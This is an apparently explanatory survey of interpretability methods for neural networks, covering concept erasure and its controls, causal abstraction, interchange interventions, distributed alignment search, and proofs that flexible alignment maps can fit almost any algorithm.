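Two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity gave similar results. Erasing the variable lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for erasing random subspaces. Each figure is an average of four runs, and Pythia's runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.35). On brackets, erasing a random subspace lowered Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.418, so the comparison is less informative there. Erasure was also usually incomplete, since only 4 of 16 runs on the pretrained models reached chance before the limit of 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds, which is fair only if they came from losing the variable rather than something correlated with it.

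Larger models show the same gap between old and refitted probes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) deleted ten directions associated with the language of the text from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a GLM model. The old probe's accuracy fell to between 24.3% and 35.7%, but a refitted linear probe could still identify the language. Deleting directions found without any language labels also made the old probe fail, so its failure is poor evidence that the deleted directions are even related to language.

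### Fair comparisons

A random deletion is a fair control only if it removes about as much as the deletion being tested. Matching the number of directions isn't always enough, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and deleting a high-variance direction may hurt performance whatever it represents. *DecodeShare* (2026) therefore matches control subspaces on the variance removed as well as on dimension. Jiang matched the variance removed to within 20% for single directions, and the control deletions never lowered relative accuracy by more than 0.004.

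A probe's direction can also have too little variance for deleting it to be a useful test. Researchers often train probes on rescaled coordinates, and converting the weights back magnifies the weights on coordinates that barely vary. For parity in Mamba-130M, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it lowered performance by 0.02%, but the deletion had hardly changed the states, so this result isn't evidence about what the network uses.

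The probe and the deletion must also act on the same numbers, but software for different network designs exposes hidden states at different points. In Mamba, one of the outputs that looks like the hidden state after a layer is the state from one layer earlier. Near either end of the network, the two differ by over 90% of the state's length. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports a similar mistake in deletions of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module. A naive deletion acted on the wrong side of the step that mixes the heads' outputs. The ranking of heads it produced had almost no correlation (0.057) with the ranking from the corrected deletion, and the two rankings shared none of their five most important heads.

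Deleting a variable is stronger evidence for an explanation when it damages only the behaviour the explanation predicts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) deleted a subspace that tracks how many characters a language model has seen on the current line. The effect was large only where the next token was a line break. The paper warns that a subspace may also carry unrelated features, though it considers this less likely here because the model uses the character count almost all the time.

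### Collateral damage

A refitted probe can show that a variable is gone, but not what else was removed with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use correlated features even when the target variable alone would give it perfect accuracy. A probe trained to maximize the margin between two groups will use any feature that moves their closest examples further apart.

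Their example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. Suppose the state has two coordinates, (profession, gender), and the two are correlated in the training data. The gender probe then learns a direction that mixes them, such as (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). The profession coordinate was 1 for both people, but its sign now depends on gender, so a classifier that never used gender becomes less accurate and less fair.

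Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use a given concept. For example, one classifier was trained to detect whether one sentence contradicts another without using the presence of words such as "never". Deleting the concept should have had no effect. But whenever the concept was correlated with the right answer in the data used for INLP, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on the concept.

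Random deletions can't reveal this error, because random directions have no special link to the correlated variable. Restoring the labels is a better check. In the original BERT experiment, restoring the labels for grammatical relations brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, which suggests that INLP had removed other information too. In the later experiment, which used LEACE, accuracy returned to 96.6%. This control can still miss damage, because the labels themselves help predict the word. For coarse tags, accuracy after restoration was 97.3%, higher than before the deletion.

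Sums with a carry have larger ones digits on average, so equalising the average states for "carry" and "no carry" also removes some information about the digits. A network that adds without computing a carry could therefore lose accuracy. Some newer erasers are designed to limit this damage. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which preserves the linear relation between the states and the task's correct answers. This is useful for fairness, but it may hide the drop in accuracy that the test is meant to detect. *MANCE* (2026) instead keeps the edited states close to ones the network naturally produces.

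### Non-linear remnants

Linear erasure leaves information that a non-linear classifier can recover. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors to chance, a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. The remaining information doesn't matter if only a linear layer follows the edited state, because that layer can't use it. In the middle of a network, the layers that follow are non-linear and may be able to use it.

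Blocking non-linear classifiers is harder than blocking linear ones. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) blocked one type of non-linear classifier, but other types still recovered gender. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that some earlier erasures looked successful mainly because the classifiers used to test them were hard to train. Erasure has since improved. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three types of classifier predicted gender from erased representations of short biographies with accuracy within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the 53.7% achieved by guessing. Accuracy for profession stayed between 73% and 75%.

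Still, hiding a variable from every possible probe can remove too much for this test. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, a strong enough probe can compute the carry from any state that holds both numbers. Hiding the carry from every such probe would therefore destroy information about the digits that any method of addition needs. A stronger eraser is less likely to miss a copy of the variable but more likely to break the network for reasons unrelated to whether it uses that variable. Ideally, the eraser would hide the variable from only the probes that the network's later layers could implement, but nobody knows in advance which those are.

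### Networks that compensate

Even a clean deletion can have a small effect if other parts of the network compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer can make another contribute more to the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) observed this compensation across several models and described it as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on in response to the damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the signal for the verdict. They then varied that signal by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. If compensation were a backup that activates on failure, other components should stay flat until the signal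 drops below some level. Instead, their contributions followed a straight line,

E(λ) = a + γλ,

where a is a baseline and γ is a fixed slope. This held for 68 of the 81 components tested, and 52 of those had a negative slope. They oppose the main signal in the intact network, and a deletion simply releases that opposition. The evidence covers one task, read at one token, plus a partial check on an older circuit in GPT-2 Small.

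Either way, a small drop doesn't prove that the network didn't use the variable. In one of Jiang's Mamba networks, deleting 23 directions left parity unreadable by any linear probe (0.514, where chance is 0.5), yet the network still solved the task. It may have used a non-linear copy, or a route that avoids that layer. Similar explanations could account for the small drop after deleting the carry subspace in Llama 3.1 8B. A network may also recompute a variable after the edited layer, so *LEACE* includes a procedure that erases it from every layer in turn.

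### Removing or replacing

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error together. BERT had to fill the blank in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The researchers edited the number of the subject, singular or plural, and used separately trained probes to check two things: whether the subject's number changed as intended, and whether the number of the other noun stayed the same. They call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability. In the final layer, the best settings gave:

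| Method | Edit | Target changed as intended | Other noun preserved | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | replaces number (linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces number (non-linear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method was reliable at every layer, and AlterRep did best only in the last three. But methods that replaced the value beat methods that removed it at almost every layer. The clearest comparison is between INLP and AlterRep, because both use the same classifiers. INLP deletes the classifiers' directions from the state, while AlterRep pushes the state across their boundaries.

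Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A removal gets a full score only if the checking probe gives singular and plural equal probability. If the probe still gives one of them 90%, the score is 0.2. The probe was trained only on unedited states, so its output on an erased state may not mean much, and Canby and colleagues did not refit it. They suspect the idea of removal itself is the problem. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so there is no natural hidden state for an erased state to match. Changing "boy" to "boys", by contrast, gives a real sentence with its own hidden state.

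## Swapping internal states to test a high-level model

Another advantage of replacing a variable's value, rather than removing it, is that the high-level model then predicts a specific output. For example, the school method of addition gives no answer for 27 + 64 if the carry is missing, but it gives 81 if the carry is changed from 1 to 0. A researcher can try to make the same change inside a network by copying in a value from a run on a sum whose carry is 0, then check whether the network outputs 81. Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for all such predictions to be correct.

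### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has variables, possible values for each variable, and rules, called mechanisms, that compute each variable from the others. For example, the school method for adding two-digit numbers is a causal model whose inputs are the digits of the two numbers. Its other variables are S (the sum of the ones digits), T (the sum of the tens digits), C (the carry) and Y (the answer). The mechanism for Y is 10 × (T + C) + the last digit of S.

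For 27 + 64, S is 11, T is 8, C is 1 and Y is 91. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set C to 0 and keep the inputs at 27 and 64, Y changes to 81, while S and T stay the same because neither depends on C.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the coordinates of its hidden states, and its mechanisms are the calculations in its layers. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set these variables exactly, which nobody can do for a brain or an economy. Asking whether a network adds numbers by carrying digits therefore means comparing two causal models, the carrying algorithm with its few variables and the network with its many.

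### Abstraction as a diagram that commutes

Comparing the two models takes a pair of translations. The first, τ, turns a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model. There are then two routes to a set of high-level values:

1. Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state with τ.
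2. Translate the intervention with ω, carry it out in the high-level model, and read off the values.

The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network N if both routes give the same values for every intervention i that ω can translate:

τ(N after i) = H after ω(i).

In mathematical terms, this condition says that a square diagram with the two models along the top and bottom commutes. Giving the network an ordinary input also counts as an intervention, so the high-level model must match the network's normal outputs as well.

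*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) defines a relation of this kind, called an exact transformation, and illustrates how it can fail. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but the total is the sum of two types, harmful LDL and protective HDL. Suppose one diet raises LDL by 10 units and another raises HDL by 10. In a high-level model that contains only the total, both diets are the same intervention, so the model must predict the same effect on heart disease. The real effects are opposite, so no rule based on the total can predict both, and trials that used different diets reached contradictory conclusions.

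τ similarly fails to recover the carry if a hidden state holds only the total. Both 27 + 64 and 50 + 41 equal 91, so they would share a hidden state, and τ would have to translate that state as carry 1 for the first sum and carry 0 for the second.

The 2017 definition is too permissive. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example of a high-level model that satisfies it despite missing a causal link it should have. The definition only requires probabilities to match, which becomes easier when it covers fewer interventions. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in several steps. They derived ω from τ, so that nobody can separately choose a convenient pairing of interventions. Their final version, constructive abstraction, also divides the low-level variables into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable. *Aligning Graphical and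 Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) writes this condition as τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ), where each τᵢ computes one high-level variable from its own cluster alone. Any leftover low-level variables go into an extra cluster that τ ignores.

Requiring clusters excludes some abstractions that a weaker notion, called strong abstraction, allows. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction has clusters, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes some that do not.

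A post from the Stanford AI Lab traces the use of these ideas on neural networks to a series of papers by Geiger and others from 2020 onwards, with the theory built on Beckers and Halpern's proposals in 2021 and 2022. Forming the clusters was difficult in neural networks because a single neuron often helps to represent several concepts and so can't belong to just one cluster. In *Causal Abstraction*, whose final version appeared in 2025, Geiger and colleagues solve this by first re-expressing the network's state in new coordinates, without losing information, and then forming the clusters from those coordinates.

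### One swap in the carry example

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, takes its new value from a second run of the same network. Suppose a researcher thinks that part of the hidden state at one layer holds the carry. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on 18 + 11 and save the value of that part.
2. Run the network on 27 + 64 as far as the same layer, and overwrite that part with the saved value.
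3. Let the remaining layers run, and read the answer.

The researcher then makes the matching swap in the high-level model. Copying the source's carry of 0 into the base gives 10 × (8 + 0) + 1 = 81, and the researcher checks whether the network also answers 81.

What makes this a demanding test is that 81 is not the right answer to either sum. If the copied part held something else, the answer should be different:

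| What the copied part holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The carry, C | 81 |
| The sum of the ones digits, S | 89 |
| The sum of the tens digits, T | 31 |
| Everything the network uses for its answer | 29 |
| Nothing the network uses | 91 |

Copying the whole hidden state (whole-state patching) may well produce 29. That would show that the location matters, but not what it represents.

One correct prediction could still be a coincidence. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a similar test on a network that adds three numbers, to see whether it first adds the first two. The base is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6). If the network does add the first two numbers first, replacing the base's intermediate sum of 4 with the source's 9 should change the answer from 9 to 14. According to the post, an answer of 14 is one piece of evidence, but the match is established only if the two models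 agree on all inputs.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, and trained networks rarely achieve it. Researchers therefore report the share of swaps that come out as predicted, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For n pairs of a base bᵢ and a source sᵢ,

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ, sᵢ) = H(bᵢ, sᵢ)].

N(bᵢ, sᵢ) is the network's answer after the swap, H(bᵢ, sᵢ) is the high-level model's answer after the matching swap, and 1[…] is 1 if the two are equal and 0 if not. Here are six invented swaps of the carry:

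| Base | Source | Carry, base → source | Predicted answer | Network's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 1 → 0 | 81 | 81 | 1 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 0 → 1 | 39 | 39 | 1 |
| 35 + 48 | 22 + 16 | 1 → 0 | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| 13 + 52 | 46 + 37 | 0 → 1 | 75 | 83 | 0 |
| 41 + 23 | 52 + 17 | 0 → 0 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 56 + 29 | 38 + 47 | 1 → 1 | 85 | 85 | 1 |

Four of the six match, so the IIA is 67%. In the third row, the swap had no effect. In the fourth, the network gave the source's answer, which suggests that the swap copied too much.

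In the last two rows, the base and the source have the same carry, so the predicted answer is the normal one and a swap that does nothing will pass. Of the four swaps that should change the answer, only two succeeded. About 45% of random two-digit sums have a carry, so if a researcher pairs them at random, the carry is the same in roughly half of the pairs. A swap that does nothing would then have an IIA of about 50% in a network that adds perfectly.

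IIA is also an average. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) instead scores a high-level model by its worst error. Suppose the swaps fail whenever the ones digits of the base sum to 10, and succeed otherwise. The worst-case score would be terrible, but the IIA would be 91%, because only 9% of random sums meet that condition.

### Finding the right coordinates

So far the researcher has had to guess which part of the hidden state to copy. Trying sets of neurons one by one is slow, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and it may fail even if the search is exhaustive. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two hidden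 neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The high-level model stores p and q separately and then combines them.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying p should change the output from false to true. If the researcher assumes that h₁ stands for p and copies h₁, its value goes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still false and the test fails.

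But the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives coordinates that are exactly x₁ and x₂. Copying the first coordinate changes (0, 1) to (1, 1). After rotating forward again, the state is (0.60, 1.28), the total is 0.08, and the output is true. The network did store p and q separately, but along rotated axes, so no single neuron held either of them.

### Distributed alignment search

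Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. To look for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher would proceed like this:

1. Choose the high-level variable (the carry), a layer and token position, and a subspace size k, say 50.
2. Start with a random rotation R, which for this model is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers.
3. Draw a base and a source, and work out from the high-level model what the answer should be after the swap.
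4. Run the network on both inputs and save the two hidden states, h_b and h_s.
5. Rotate both states, replace the first k coordinates of the base's with those of the source's, and rotate back.
6. Put the result into the base run and let the network continue.
7. Compute the loss, −log p(predicted answer), which is small if the network gives the predicted answer a high probability.
8. Adjust R slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 3 with a new pair.
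9. When training ends, measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in it.

Step 5 as a formula is

h* = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s),

where P₁ keeps the first k rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. With k = 1, only one direction v matters, and the formula becomes h* = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v. The edit in the first section, which took the state (4, 2, 5) from a value of 4 along v to a value of −3, was a swap of this kind.

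Training changes only R, while the network's weights and the rules of the high-level model stay fixed. The main difference from training a probe is that the researcher has to trace the effect of small changes through all the later layers to adjust R. DAS is trained to find a direction that changes the answer the way a carry would, whereas a probe is trained to find one that predicts the carry.

Like a probe, though, DAS searches for a positive result, taking the high-level model as given and looking for whatever subspace makes that model's predictions hold. A larger subspace gives the search more freedom. With k = 1 it has to find 4,096 numbers, as many as a linear probe has weights, but with k = 2,048 it has to find more than eight million. The DAS paper notes that the method would also work with non-linear maps in place of rotations, which would add much more freedom.

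### The hierarchical equality experiment

The first experiment in the DAS paper used a task from psychology. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal:

(w = x) = (y = z).

So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious method is to check whether the objects in each pair match, then compare the two results. Other methods also get every answer right, such as remembering all four objects and making all the comparisons in the final step.

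Geiger, Wu and their co-authors trained a network with three hidden layers on this task, using random vectors as the objects, until it was perfect even on vectors it had never seen. They then ran DAS with three high-level models. One had variables for both equalities, one had a variable only for the first equality, and one had a variable only for the identity of the first object. All three solve the task perfectly, so outputs alone could not tell them apart. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer, where about 0.50 is chance:

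| High-level variables | DAS | Best set of neurons found by search | Neurons closest to the DAS solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The first two models are compatible because the second is a less detailed version of the first. The scores for both equalities fell to at most 0.67 in the second layer and to about chance in the third, as one would expect if the network had begun to combine the two results.

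These are the best results from three training runs, and Geiger and colleagues scored them on the same swaps they had used for training. The rotation behind the perfect score could hardly have memorised those swaps, because it acted on a layer of 16 neurons and so had only 256 entries, while the training set had 640,000 examples.

The researchers also tested whether the "first equality" subspace held an equality or the two objects, which a later layer would then compare. They kept the learned subspace fixed and trained a second rotation inside it to find the identity of the first object. The IIA was at most 0.51, so they concluded that the network had computed the equality itself rather than merely storing the objects.

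The same check gave the opposite result in their second experiment, on a version of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed by one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found subspaces for both with an IIA of 1.00. But the subspace for the first variable split into parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The researchers describe this subspace as a "data structure" that holds two words rather than a representation of how they are related.

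Even an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% doesn't show that the network has computed the variable by the layer where the states are swapped. For example, a subspace that passes this test for the carry in an addition problem might contain copies of the two ones digits, which a later layer adds up.

The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks, which solved the equality task no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but the IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the 16-number input. The researchers took these results as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The results only partly support that conclusion, because the rise shows that DAS can exploit random structure when there is enough of it, and large language models have very large hidden states.

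### Boundless DAS

Ordinary DAS requires the researcher to choose the subspace size k in advance, and trying every size from 1 to 4,096 would take too long. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size during training. Each rotated coordinate of the new state is a weighted mixture of the base's value and the source's, and the weights depend on learned boundaries that mark where each variable's subspace starts and ends. The boundaries start out blurred so that gradient descent can move them, then sharpen during training until each coordinate is either swapped completely or left alone. If a subspace shrinks to nothing, the method found no causal role for the variable at that location.

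Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it was right 85% of the time. They compared four high-level models, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

| High-level variables | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 |
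| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 |
| The two prices, stored together as one interval | 0.72 |

Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two and 0.60 for the last two, so the real gap is larger than the gap in raw scores. The variables took up only 5–10% of the hidden state. The alignments also transferred well. A rotation trained on one pair of prices had an IIA of 0.94 on that pair and 0.95 on a different pair. The score was still 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

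On an untrained network of the same design, the method found an alignment with an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. Its IIA dropped to 0% on every transfer test. Wu and colleagues suggest that very large models may be more prone to such chance alignments, which makes the transfer tests more valuable than the original scores.

They concluded that Alpaca solves the task *because* it implements a simple algorithm with these variables. The results favour the account in which Alpaca compares the amount with each price over the two rival accounts they tested. But IIA alone can't establish that Alpaca normally gets its answers this way.

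### What a high IIA leaves unchecked

Relying on the formal theory, Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% would mean they had "positively identified a correct causal structure", though perhaps not the only one. But a measured IIA covers much less than the commuting diagram does.

The diagram requires every high-level variable to have the right value after an intervention, whereas IIA compares only the final outputs. Suppose a researcher has found subspaces for both S, the sum of the ones digits, and C, the carry. Copying S from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change C to 0 and the answer to 89. If the network answers 89, IIA counts the swap as a success, even if the subspace for C still holds a 1. In that case, S affects the answer without going through the supposed carry, and the explanation is wrong about the carry step.

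IIA also doesn't measure anything the alignment leaves out. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe three operations that turn a network into a high-level model: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging the values of each group. For the carry, this might mean dropping all but 50 of the 4,096 rotated coordinates, treating those 50 as one variable, and counting every value they take as either 0 or 1. The score doesn't depend on what the other 4,046 coordinates represent. They might contain a second copy of the carry, or do the addition by a different method that the swap happens to override. Some newer error measures do test these unmapped parts.

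A swap test can also miss failures on inputs that nobody tried. Researchers can check every case if the system is small enough. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for the equality task with three possible shapes, which allows only 81 inputs. These give 6,561 pairs of a base and a source and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, and their code confirms that the network matches the algorithm on all of them. Two-digit sums allow 8,100 prompts and more than 65 million pairs, so researchers test a sample. The score then depends on how they draw the sample, and it doesn't measure whether the algorithm fits sums of three numbers, where the carry can be 2.

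Finally, the alignment gives a meaning only to values that some input produces. If a coordinate ranges from −3 to 4 on real sums, the high-level model makes no prediction about a value of 50. In the extreme case, where a coordinate has the same value on every input, copying it from one run to another changes nothing. An interchange intervention therefore can't reveal its effect, but setting it to a new value might change the answer. Geiger and colleagues use this limit to distinguish learning how a network reasons from learning how to control it. The distinction is harder to maintain when a swap replaces only part of a hidden state, because the 50 copied coordinates come from one real sum and the rest from another, and the network may never produce that combination on its own.

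## Flexible alignment maps that fit almost any network

DAS searches with rotations, so it can only find variables that a network stores in linear subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, and a more flexible one could also find variables stored along curves or in the size of a vector. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on the map's flexibility, then under fairly mild assumptions a network passes the causal abstraction test for every algorithm that solves its task.

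The theorem applies even to absurd algorithms. Suppose someone proposes that Llama 3.1 8B adds by first checking whether the first number is prime. Their high-level model stores the result of the check in a variable Z, then outputs the sum if Z is correct and the sum plus 37 if it is wrong. On ordinary inputs Z is always correct, so the high-level model always adds correctly. But if Z is copied from 13 + 52 into 27 + 64, it wrongly marks 27 as prime, and the predicted answer is 91 + 37 = 128. If the theorem's assumptions hold, there is an alignment map under which every such swap in Llama gives the answer the high-level model predicts.

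### The theorem and its assumptions

Formally, any algorithm H is an *input-restricted distributed abstraction* of any network N if H and N satisfy the theorem's five assumptions.

"Distributed" means that an invertible map at each layer re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates, and that each variable of H has its own separate set of those coordinates. "Input-restricted" means that the condition from the previous section, τ(N after i) = H after ω(i), must hold for every swap i but need not hold for other interventions. A swap copies in values that the network computes on some input (possibly after other swaps).

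A perfect IIA requires only that the final answers match. Under the theorem's map, the intermediate variables also take the values the algorithm predicts after every swap, so checking them would not rule out the prime-number explanation.

The assumptions are:

1. **The inputs are countable**, so that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, which consists of finite strings from a finite list of tokens, and of digital images. It is not true of a network whose inputs can be any real numbers.
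2. **No two inputs produce the same hidden states at any layer.** Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. Their proof covers the states at all positions of a layer taken together. Most swaps change a single position, and for that case they only conjecture that the same is true.
3. **Every answer is reachable from every layer**, meaning that some hidden state makes the network prefer that answer to all others. A language model can break this assumption if its last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, though that seems to be rare in practice.
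4. **The network is big enough for the algorithm.** There must be a coordinate for each variable, in the right order, and at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
5. **The network solves the task.** It must give the right answer on every input.

For a large language model and a simple algorithm, the first and fourth assumptions are safe. The fifth is rarely true exactly, but a researcher can limit the inputs to those the model gets right. The second assumption, which Pimentel and colleagues also needed for their argument about probes, matters most. In practice, trained networks discard some information, or at least compress it into very small differences, and this affects the experimental results.

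### How the proof works

The proof constructs the map. For the carry explanation, we can assume for simplicity that the layer has two new coordinates, one for the carry and one spare.

1. Give every real hidden state its own label, and write that label in both coordinates. The state for 27 + 64 might become (0.1, 0.1) and the state for 18 + 11 might become (0.2, 0.2). There are enough labels because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not.
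2. Read the carry from its coordinate by looking up the label. The label 0.1 means 27 + 64, so the carry is 1. The label 0.2 means 18 + 11, so the carry is 0.
3. Copy the carry coordinate from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64. The result is (0.2, 0.1). No input produces this pair, because the two coordinates of a real state always match.
4. Decide which hidden state (0.2, 0.1) should turn back into. Since the pair never occurs naturally, the map is free to send it anywhere. The pair identifies both the source and the base, so it also determines the algorithm's answer, 81. Send it to a hidden state from which the network outputs 81.

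The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Because the network is continuous, all states close enough to this one also give 81, so there are uncountably many such states. There are only countably many swapped pairs, so each pair can have its own state, which keeps the map invertible. The full proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry forward the information that later variables depend on.

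This construction does not depend on the carry. The prime-number explanation also passes if the map sends each swapped pair to a state that gives the sum plus 37 whenever that explanation predicts that result.

The map is a lookup table that holds the algorithm's answer for every combination of base and source inputs. For two-digit sums, that is more than 65 million entries. The network's remaining layers only have to turn a hidden state into the answer it already stands for, so the match is not evidence of how the network adds. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting, since building it requires perfect knowledge of the hidden states and of everything the network does with them.

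With a rotation, the swapped state has to be the sum of one part of the base's state and one part of the source's. A researcher can choose which parts to combine, but cannot choose the swapped state separately for each pair.

### Small networks

The table in the proof could be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tested how much of the problem occurs in practice by repeating the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map. The simplest selected individual neurons, the second was the usual linear map, and the most flexible was a RevNet, a small neural network whose steps can all be undone exactly. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and scored it on 10,000 new ones.

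With linear maps, the IIA for the two equalities fell substantially by the third layer, as in the original DAS experiment. With a ten-layer RevNet, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so a researcher using this more flexible map would have lost the evidence about where the network performs each computation.

They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. With the most flexible map, the best of five runs had an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

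A more direct test used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where a, b and c each say whether two objects are equal. One method, And-Or-And, first works out "a and b" and "b and c". Another, And-Or, works out b and "a or c", then checks that both are true. The researchers trained one network so that swapping particular neurons in its second layer had the effects And-Or-And predicts, and another to do the same for And-Or. They froze both networks and searched each for both algorithms. The approximate IIA in the second layer was:

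| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The right algorithm ranks first both times with the linear map, while the non-linear map barely separates the algorithms. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the results on random networks, because these networks solve the task, like most networks researchers want to explain.

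### The explanation that stayed near 50%

In the equality task, the IIA for the algorithm based on the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even the RevNet, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist.

Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA never rose above 0.55, even on the training swaps. When they cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, it rose above 0.99. Because the RevNet could memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one, they concluded that it probably lacked the capacity for the map that the proof describes. They then checked whether the network had merged different inputs. In ten rounds of 1.28 million random inputs, no two had the same hidden state.

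The distances between states may explain why this map is so hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest pairs of states that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pairs that disagreed were about 0.015 apart. The first object's identity is still present, but only in tiny differences between states that the network has packed together, so a map has to separate those states to track the object.

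This result could also count in the test's favour, because the network probably doesn't use the object's identity at that stage and the test rejected an explanation in which it does. But the rejection depended on the size of the RevNet, which the researchers had not chosen with this in mind. With a larger RevNet, the test might have accepted the explanation.

### Untrained language models

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification, a standard task in interpretability research. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the language model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and the model outputs the other name. Only the two names count as possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

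Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They swapped half of the re-expressed coordinates in the middle layer and trained each map on a million swaps. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. After full training, only the two larger models can do the task, but the maps also aligned the two smaller ones with the algorithm. The small models were harder to align after training than before. The researchers suggest that the hidden states of small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

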